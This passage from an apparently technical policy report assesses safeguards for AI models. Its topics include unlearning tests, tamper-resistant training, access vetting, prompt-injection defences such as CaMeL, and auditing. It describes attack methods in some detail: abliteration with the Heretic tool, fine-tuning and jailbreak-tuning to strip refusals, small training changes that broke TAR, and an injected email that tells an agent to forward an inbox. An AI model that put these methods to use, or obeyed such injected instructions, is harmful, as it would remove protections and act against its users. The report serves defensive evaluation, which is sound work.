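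The developer of a hosted model can switch off a classifier for a vetted virologist, but knowledge missing from the model is unavailable to every user. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could give trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive material. This would take advantage of the model's ability to use dangerous information supplied as text, which is otherwise a weakness of the safeguard. The developer could also confine the knowledge to parts of the network that can be removed for ordinary users. With an open-weight model, an attacker can restore any knowledge that a virologist can.

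### Relearning cost compared with a model that never saw the data

"We removed dangerous knowledge" becomes testable when somebody measures how much it costs to put the knowledge back, compared with teaching it to a model that never had it:

relearning ratio = cost of teaching the tested model ÷ cost of teaching a comparable model that never saw the data

The test divides the training steps or computation an unlearned model needs to reach a fixed score by the amount a model that never saw the data needs, using the same documents for both. If the unlearned model needs 200 steps and the other model needs 10,000 (both figures are invented), the ratio is 0.02, and unlearning had hidden nearly all of the knowledge without removing it. A ratio near 1 suggests that the knowledge is gone.

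Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time means little without such a baseline and can mislead when a developer has trained a model to resist fine-tuning. The model might learn slowly while still holding the knowledge, so testers should also retrain it on some facts and ask it about others.

The comparison model has to match the tested one in size and general ability, because a more capable model learns any subject faster. Training a second frontier model for this would be extremely expensive, but a developer can make the comparison on small models instead. O'Brien and colleagues have published such models, both filtered and unfiltered. An auditor could apply a company's unlearning method to the unfiltered model and check whether it then relearns the removed knowledge as slowly as the filtered one. The result would not transfer perfectly to a model hundreds of times larger, but if the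 method fails on the small model, there is little reason to trust it on the large one.

For data filtering, the evidence supports roughly the claim that an attacker with the weights, a stated number of documents on the subject and a stated amount of computation can't raise the model above a given score on a secret test of listed facts, provided the test supplies no reference material. The strongest public result is for biology and a small model, and covers about 24,000 documents and 10,000 steps. A developer of a larger model should repeat the attack with more documents and computation, include questions that aren't multiple-choice, and report separately how the model does when the relevant text is in the prompt. It should also measure how much the filter reduces the model's usefulness to working virologists, whose subject O'Brien and colleagues left out of their test of harmless biology.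 For hacking, the defensible claim is much weaker. It is that the released model scores lower, by a stated margin on a stated test, than an otherwise identical one trained on the full data.

Unlearning currently supports only the claim that customers of a hosted model, who can't change its weights, will rarely get the listed facts, even when they reword their questions or supply examples. The tester has to try both rewording and examples, since simple versions of each have worked against RMU. A developer who says that unlearning also protects a model whose weights are public or stolen should have to show a relearning ratio near 1 and a low recovery rate on facts the attacker did not train on. None of the three unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested would meet this standard.

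## Tamper-resistant training for models whose weights are public

Ordinary refusal training and unlearning both fail quickly when an attacker can retrain the model. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly attacks its own model in this way and adjusts the weights until the attack stops working.

### What changes on release

Anyone who downloads a model can delete the filters supplied with it, retrain the model and share the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Measure 5.1, which names fine-tuning attacks, still applies after release,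 so any safeguard meant to satisfy it has to be built into the weights and survive such attacks.

A Financial Times investigation in May 2026, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), showed how easily people can remove refusals. Reporters used Heretic, a tool on the code-sharing site GitHub, to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered one about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space.

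The ten-minute figure applies only to the Meta model. The closest equivalent for Google comes from Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who said he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. He also said people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total.

The investigation describes abliteration, a technique that erases the refusal direction Arditi and colleagues found and requires no fine-tuning on harmful examples. Google called it "a known technical challenge facing all open models". A person close to Meta said the company assesses what its models can do before release and holds back any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. The tests show that the altered models comply with harmful requests, but not how much the answers would help an attacker, which depends on the model's knowledge.

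### How TAR trains against an attacker

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier researchers had tried similar ideas on small language models and image classifiers. TAR solves one optimisation problem inside another: an inner loop plays the attacker and an outer loop plays the defender. For dangerous biology, it works as follows:

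1. The developer applies ordinary unlearning, so that the model starts out doing badly on dangerous questions.
2. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. In the outer loop, the developer measures how confidently the attacked copy predicts dangerous text, and calculates which change to its weights would make it less confident.
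4. The developer makes that change to the original model, along with a second change that protects its performance on harmless text.
5. The developer discards the copy and repeats the process 750 times, varying the simulated attack.

In slightly simplified notation, the outer loop looks for weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

- attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and E_attack is the average over such attacks.
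- L_TR is low when the attack has failed.
- L_retain is the model's prediction error on harmless text, plus a penalty if its activations on that text drift from what they were before the outer loop began.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each part counts. For biology they were 4 and 1.

Suppose a change to the weights lowers L_TR by 0.1 and raises L_retain by 0.3 (both figures are invented). The total changes by 4 × (−0.1) + 0.3 = −0.1, so training can make this change even though the model gets worse at ordinary tasks.

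The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions as evenly as possible over all possible next words. In training, this eventually held the simulated attacker back at every step. When they instead rewarded large errors on dangerous text after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's error shoot up in the first few steps, but the error soon came down again.

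They then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on a general knowledge test.

| | General knowledge | Dangerous biology before attack | Dangerous biology after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU unlearning | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
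| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points on average over biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

### Small changes that broke TAR

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran some of these attacks on the published model, using the original code. They ran three of the attacks five times each with different random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In the original results, two of the three had failed completely and the third had reached about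 45% on the biology questions. In the new results, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, and the best run is the relevant measure because an attacker can discard the others.

Two other small changes made the attacks more reliable: switching to a widely used fine-tuning program and lengthening the warm-up, in which training starts with very small updates and gradually increases them. Qi and colleagues traced this to the first few steps of an attack, when the TAR model produces enormous updates that wreck its performance. An attacker who starts with small updates avoids the problem. This weakness looks much like the one Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid through their choice of L_TR.

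Fine-tuning on text that TAR's training had treated as harmless also largely restored the dangerous knowledge, so much of it must still have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues found the same problem in RepNoise, a defence meant to remove harmful information by pushing the model's activations towards noise. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid the defence.

The original average also obscured TAR's weakness against low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common, low-compute method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. LoRA largely broke TAR even in the original tests, but only two of the 28 attacks used it, so they made up only 7% of the average. Another 20 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset.

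TAR also did more damage than the general knowledge test showed. The model often answered simple questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. On one set of harmful requests unrelated to weapons knowledge, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and reports that results vary with LoRA-style attacks and unfamiliar learning rates (the size of each update). Casper and colleagues report a similar figure from tests by other researchers, in which the best methods resist several hundred steps, although defence papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples.

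### Defences and benchmarks since TAR

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 defences into two strategies. "Anchoring" defences, including TAR, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let the attacker train the model but try to make its general ability collapse as a result. One of them, SDD, teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that an attacker who trains this habit away will also ruin the model's ability to follow instructions.

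All 15 defences assume a limited attacker, for example one who trains only briefly or changes the weights only slightly. Zloczower and colleagues therefore tested six of them against an attacker who keeps training. They applied each defence to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three full passes, at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

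A defence counted as eroded if harmfulness ended above its starting point, which is a low bar. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. But a developer could not have known in advance that VAA would work on that model and not on the others.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searches for the strongest attack instead of extending a fixed one. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. It kept the setting that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on a knowledge test by more than 10%, because an attacker gains little from a model that complies with requests but lacks the knowledge to help. Without this limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

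Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The most effective attack was usually a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the same model's without TAR, but before any attack it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% without TAR. In a smaller experiment, size didn't protect Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples.

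Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could be useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing that they include a few bad examples. A deliberate attacker would use a higher proportion of harmful data, and after the full LoRA attack, models trained with any version of the two defences in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

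One way to strengthen TAR's approach is to simulate longer attacks, but running a new one for every outer step takes too much computation. PATCHER, introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights and reuses it for many defence steps. If δ is that change, the defender minimises:

α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

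L_safe is the model's error on examples of safe answers, and α sets how much the attacked version's error counts. The model therefore learns to answer safely with and without the attacker's change.

PATCHER's headline result is a cut in attack success of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three sets of harmful requests, compared with the next best method, ordinary fine-tuning with no special defence. All three figures come from attacks that used the same training data. When the attacker used a different dataset, Toxic-DPO, success on the first set of requests fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%, a cut of about 6%. Most tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. TAR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations of attack and test.

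*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* questions the focus on fine-tuning. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can manipulate its prompts or activations without any training, and with far fewer resources. A developer who has tested a model only against fine-tuning therefore can't claim that it is tamper-resistant in general.

### Fine-tuning for harm before release

A developer can also test what a model could do without its safeguards, on the assumption that attackers will remove them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the company's High threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

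Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges.

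The biology version beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of the company's internal tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. With browsing, the biology version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 on tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. Training on hacking barely helped, and every model tested scored 0% in the simulated computer networks unless it received hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach High.

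This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate because it accounts for an attacker removing every refusal. But it depends on how well OpenAI simulated an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The result also dates from August 2025. Attack methods and tools keep improving while the released weights stay the same, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if a later test has a worse result.

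Few developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that open-weight developers comprehensively test what their models can do once safeguards are removed.

### Is it enough to add little to existing risk?

OpenAI's second question concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do. The argument for this test is that attackers will use the best model they can get. If a new model is no better at helping with weapons than one people can already download, withholding it prevents very little harm and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. Wallace and colleagues relied on this comparison more than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after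 publishing the weights.

The argument is strong when the comparison is with a model that anyone can already download, but weaker when it is with a hosted model such as o3. OpenAI still controls o3's safeguards, so an open-weight model that only matches o3's capabilities could still give attackers something new.

The main objection is that the baseline rises with each release. As an invented example, suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of dangerous ability, and each new model may score up to 3 points more than the last. After ten releases the best score could reach 70%, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

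An absolute limit prevents this gradual rise, provided it applies to everyone. OpenAI's first question sets one, since a model that attackers could fine-tune to High would fail even if many similar models were already public. The two tests conflict once some developer has released a model above the limit. A developer who withholds the next one may then lose customers for little gain in safety, which is a reason to enforce the limit before the first such release. A regulator should therefore ask for both results and fix the list of comparison models at a stated date, so that developers can't cite each other's latest releases.

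### Stating the attacker's budget

Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing from the way testers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model's weights might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> The attacker has the released weights, 10,000 harmful examples and EUR 10,000 for computing. Each attempt may last up to 5,000 training steps. The attacker may use full fine-tuning, LoRA, jailbreak-tuning, abliteration and direct changes to activations, and may retry with new settings and random seeds until the money runs out. No attempt raises the model above 35% on a secret multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge while preserving 90% of its general ability. Before any attack, the safeguard lowers the model's general ability by no more than two points.

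The claim has to state the number of examples and the amount of money because a "step" has no fixed size. In the attacks on TAR, one step covered either 32 or 64 examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that even attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At EUR 50 each, the attacker in this example could make 200 attempts, so a safeguard with a 99% chance of withstanding each one would still probably fail at least once.

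Testers can also double the number of steps and check whether the attack does better, a test that Zloczower and colleagues take from earlier work on adversarial attacks. If the attack does better, the claim should cover only the budget already tested. The requirement should also state which AI tools the attacker has. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an AI model can do the engineering, a safeguard can do little more than raise the attacker's costs.

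No current training method justifies a claim like this one. TAR's best evidence covers a few hundred fine-tuning steps under some settings, and fine-tuning with LoRA can break TAR. With PATCHER, most attacks still succeed in some tests on a small model. At most, the evidence shows that certain defences reduce the damage from brief fine-tuning on data with few harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues describe technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall, although filtering training data has given more durable protection for some kinds of knowledge.

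A developer who publishes weights therefore can't currently meet Measure 5.1 by citing tamper-resistant training. A stronger argument would be based on a worst-case test showing that the risk would be acceptable even if attackers removed every safeguard. If the model fine-tuned for this test exceeds the risk limit, the developer should keep the weights private.

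## Limits on access, tools and architecture

Some safeguards don't rely on the model to refuse requests. Developers can keep the weights private and decide who may use a hosted model, and product builders can restrict what an agent can access. Some researchers are also trying to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that a developer can delete.

### Vetting users

Every other access limit depends on withholding the weights, because a developer can't turn away a customer who already has a copy of the model. A developer that hosts its model can offer a guarded version to the public and a less restricted one to trusted partners, as with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The partners belong to Project Glasswing, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it vets them. The June shutdown showed that Anthropic could not reliably check its ordinary customers' nationality.

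OpenAI has published more about its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that the programme had gained two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals, companies and governments can apply, but approval is not automatic. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security skills, the defensive work they plan, the account they will use and "verification or trust information". Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidance says the access granted depends on identity checks, risk and intended use.

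A user's access level can make a large difference to the response. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's responses to a request for an attack on a known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. With default access, the system flagged the chat, or the model declined to write an exploit and offered defensive help such as a version scanner. With trusted access, the model produced a vulnerable test server and exploit code to run against it.

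OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised model, under tighter control. At its launch on 5 November, only a small number of approved customers received access, according to Shao (2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). The software directory TrustList (2026, *GPT-6-Cyber*) lists the conditions for access as Daybreak Red membership, a separate approval for the model, single sign-on and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

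Those login rules matter because an attacker can either lie on an application or steal an honest applicant's account. Suppose a developer approves 500 organisations and each has a 1% chance per year of having a login stolen (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A requirement for vetted access should therefore cover false applications and stolen accounts separately. It might give testers ten false applications and one stolen login, and require the developer to reject all ten applications and suspend the stolen account within four hours. As with ten failed red teams, ten rejections would still be consistent with false applications succeeding up to about 26% of the time.

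### Least privilege, sandboxes and confirmation

Vetting users doesn't protect an honest user whose agent reads a malicious email. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend restricting an agent that has read untrusted text so that the text can't trigger any harmful action.

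The oldest such restriction is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, uses the term "excessive agency" for a system that can act beyond its intended scope. A short list of permitted commands is not enough to prevent misuse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that can only find and move files. An injected instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, so its permissions must also specify folders and destinations.

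A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run code with only the connections it needs. It limits the damage bad code can do to other systems. But an agent that analyses a company database inside a sandbox can still leak the data through the charts and answers it produces.

Developers can also make the agent ask before it does something irreversible. This is easy for a user who can read a draft email on a screen, but harder through a voice assistant. Attackers can encode stolen data in non-printing characters that even a careful user won't see. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who have to approve everything stop reading. If users wrongly approve 2% of malicious requests (an invented figure), an attacker who shows users 50 of them has a 64% chance of at least one approval. Confirmation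 works best for actions that are rare and easy to check.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines several of these restrictions. Willison explains CaMeL with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker could alter that email so that it gives the attacker's address as Bob's and tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox.

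1. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags the text as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model with no tools reads the email and returns an address. The instruction to forward the inbox has no effect, because this model can't send anything and the program contains no forwarding step.
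4. The address it returns is the attacker's. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy that recipients must be trusted. The attacker's address isn't a known contact, so the system asks the user to approve it.

Willison had proposed the two-model design himself in 2023. Without the tags and the policy, the reminder would have gone to the attacker.

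Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection. They ran nine attacks on each of the 16 tasks and repeated everything three times. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
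| GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

Turning the policies on stopped the few attacks that had succeeded, but it reduced CaMeL's usefulness by nearly half. Most of the security came from fixing the program in advance. In about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the program never contains the action the attacker needs. A real attacker would concentrate on the remaining third and could adapt to the defence, unlike a fixed set of nine attacks.

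*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable, crediting CaMeL with blocking nearly all attacks at comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues built a competing system and tested only 16 tasks, so their figures should be treated with some caution. But they cite a separate comparison on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21. Another system there fell from 15 to 8 when its developers switched on similar policies. The loss in task completion looks real, though its size probably depends on how strict the policies are.

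The loss can be larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write a complete program, with branches for whatever might appear, before any part of the system looked at the screen. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when the system had five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without this protection, the isolated version completed 62 within five attempts and only 31 on the first.

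An attacker can't add steps to such a program but can influence which branch it takes, for instance with a fake cookie notice that leads to a malicious website. Policies help little here because the coordinates of a click don't show what it will do. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking the screen with a second model and with the page's underlying code, but their attacks got past both.

### Which guarantee is formal

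CaMeL's fixed program guarantees by design that nothing in the email can add a step, even if the models are easy to fool, because the privileged model never reads the email. The tags offer a weaker guarantee, since nobody has proved that they catch every flow of data. In one gap that Garby and colleagues found, a program starts with the label "rich" and removes it only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, so CaMeL never tags the label as secret. An email sent because of the label then reveals that the balance is high.

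Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language, LLMbda, and proved that such leaks don't happen in it. Roughly, if two runs differ only in secret data, an outsider has the same chance of seeing any given result in both. Similarly, changing only the untrusted data doesn't change the chance of any given trusted action. The proof covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and the proof-checking software Lean has verified it. The one exception is that an outsider may learn something from whether a program finishes.

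An agent built in LLMbda and running on GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the banking tasks and resisted 430 of 432 attacks. Both failures came from a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it specifies, and the attacker has replaced the file. To make such tasks possible, LLMbda lets a program "endorse" untrusted data, which exempts it from the check. Removing endorsement lowered the success rate on another model, Qwen3.7-plus, from 75% to 62.5%.

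The proof also assumes that the builder has labelled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. It doesn't show whether a trusted message is true. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a Microsoft system called FIDES and reports a formal model and a modest loss of usefulness. However, Garby and colleagues note that the paper's theorem covers one fixed type of agent and doesn't account for some indirect leaks.

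None of this stops a malicious customer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL assumes the user's own request is trustworthy. CaMeL protects the user from outsiders, but it would carry out a user's plan to attack somebody else.

### "Secure by default" for an agent

That limitation also explains why "secure by default" suits agent permissions better than refusals or vetting. Someone whose email agent might obey a stranger wants the protection, as a customer of ordinary software does. A factory reset is useful for the same reason.

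The sample below is for an agent that handles email, files and web research in a small company. All the settings are illustrations.

| Function | Default | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads the inbox; sends only to saved contacts | User, one recipient at a time, after seeing the full address and message |
| Files | One folder; deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | User can add folders; nobody can switch off recovery |
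| Web | Reads pages; can't log in, upload or submit forms | Administrator, one site at a time |
| Payments | Off | Administrator, with a limit per payment; the user confirms each one |
| Code | Runs in a sandbox without network access or stored passwords | Nobody |
| Text from outside | Tagged as untrusted; can't add steps to the plan | Nobody |
| Permissions | Expire when the task ends | Administrator, for up to a week |
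| Log | Records each action and the data behind it for 90 days | Administrator can only lengthen it |

By default, the product requires confirmation only when an email goes to a stranger or money leaves the account, so users should see few enough requests to read them. To match the 2023 software guidance, the product should ship with these settings at no extra charge and warn anyone who loosens them.

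### Putting knowledge where it can be removed

Fable 5 contains all the knowledge in Mythos 5, so its safety depends on its classifiers. A public version without the dangerous knowledge would be safer, but training a separate frontier model for each group of customers would cost far too much. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to produce several versions from one training run.

During training, software calculates gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of the resulting weight changes depending on the text. If virology papers can change only a reserved group of weights, knowledge of virology should collect there, and the developer can later delete the group. They first tried removing knowledge from a language model with 28 million parameters, trained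 on children's stories, and targeted the stories that mention forests or trees. The largest model they tried had 700 million parameters.

Routing has an advantage over data filtering when the labels are wrong. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it in full. With routing, knowledge from unlabelled documents still tends to end up in the reserved weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove from a bilingual model and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

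Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring normal performance on biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. After RMU unlearning, it took 50. The method needed roughly 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues expect that the model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt, as filtered models can.

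In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be on or off, so one model has 16 possible versions. A developer could offer the cybersecurity module only to vetted customers, or delete it before publishing the weights.

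In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing modules worked about as well as filtering the training data. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 600 times as many parameters. Roland and colleagues also have not tested what happens when a developer then trains the model to be an assistant. Their fine-tuning attack used about 500,000 tokens, whereas the one in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million. They measured how well the models predict text, which doesn't directly show whether a model can help with an attack. Finally, removing a module works only for abilities that can be separated from the rest of the model, and much of Kimi's hacking ability seems to come from general coding skill, which no developer would want to delete.

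### Quantitative safety guarantees

The Code's list of example safeguards also includes "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Unlike a series of failed attacks, a mathematical proof can cover every possible attack, but only if the harm is defined precisely. The requirement "No payment goes to an account outside this list" is precise enough for a proof, but "The model doesn't help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous" isn't, because a proof would need an exact definition of "help".

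Of the systems described here, LLMbda comes closest to a guarantee, but its proof covers only the software around the model, not what the model knows or writes. The proof also gives no overall probability of harm. To estimate one, a developer would have to add up the chances that the proof's assumptions fail, for example because a source is wrongly labelled or a user approves a bad payment. Those estimates would come from ordinary testing, so the total would be only as reliable as they are. The evidence for LLMbda comes from one set of simulated banking tasks, so it falls far short of a guarantee about a frontier model in general use.

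### Who is responsible for the product

The Code is voluntary, and its commitments are written for model providers. Many of the limits in this section are the responsibility of whoever builds the product, often a different company. A model provider may not know that a customer has connected its model to a payroll system, and the customer may not know how often the model obeys hidden instructions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen such information gaps between the model provider, the system provider and the organisation that uses the system.

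The AI Act places duties on system providers, but most apply only to high-risk uses such as determining access to education. Those duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Act may therefore set few specific rules for the permissions of an ordinary email agent. The Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to be sold in a secure default configuration, might fill part of this gap for agents sold as software, but not before December 2027.

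Model providers can already act on this, since the Code's examples include safety tools for other actors. A provider could publish a tested default configuration and the rate at which its model obeys injected instructions without it. If its case for release relies on product builders using a sandbox, the provider should state this in its report to the AI Office and require the sandbox in its contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic build their own agents, Codex and Claude Code, and can set those defaults directly. The publisher of an open-weight model can recommend a configuration but has little chance of enforcing it.

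### Checking settings, attacks and proofs

Configuration review is the simplest check. A reviewer installs the agent as a new customer would, compares every setting with the published list, and tries to change the settings that should be locked. For vetted access, the reviewer samples approved accounts, checks the evidence behind each approval, and looks for unused permissions and people who have left the organisation. For a model with removable modules, the reviewer confirms that the public service runs without them. These checks show that the limits are in place but give little indication of how well they hold.

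Penetration testing checks whether these limits hold by having hired attackers try to break in. Testers plant instructions in emails, files and web pages, adapt them to the defence, and try to escape from the sandbox. They also submit false applications and use a stolen login. They should count completed harmful actions, because an agent that repeats an attacker's text but can't act on it has done little damage. They should also record how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, since strict policies can make it less useful, as the results for CaMeL show. Removable modules need to be tested with the fine-tuning attacks used on filtered and unlearned models.

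Proof inspection applies only where a developer claims a formal guarantee. Lean can check the reasoning automatically, so the inspector's time is better spent checking whether the theorem matches the claim and whether its assumptions are true of the product. One assumption is that the product runs the same software the proof describes. LLMbda does well here because the proof is about the program that actually calls the model. The inspector still has to check each tool for mislabeled sources, missing checks and endorsements that let untrusted data through.

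## How auditors can check a claimed strength

Each safeguard needs its own tests, but every audit goes through the same stages. The auditor defines the claim to be tested, obtains access, measures the model without its safeguards, attacks the safeguarded version, estimates the remaining risk, reports the result, and tests again when something changes. The Code has rules for almost all of these stages, though they bind only the companies that signed it.

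A developer who has followed the AI Security Institute's five-step process will already have its evidence and argument in writing. The auditor then checks the evidence and looks for flaws in the argument.

### Fixing the claim

The auditor and the developer should agree in writing on all six parts of the requirement before testing starts. Otherwise a developer who sees a jailbreak succeed can decide that the attacker was too skilled, and an auditor who finds nothing can keep widening the definition of failure. They should also record exactly which version they are testing, including the classifiers, their thresholds and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The Code's glossary notes that one model can have many versions with different tools and safeguards, so a result for one may not apply to the version customers use.

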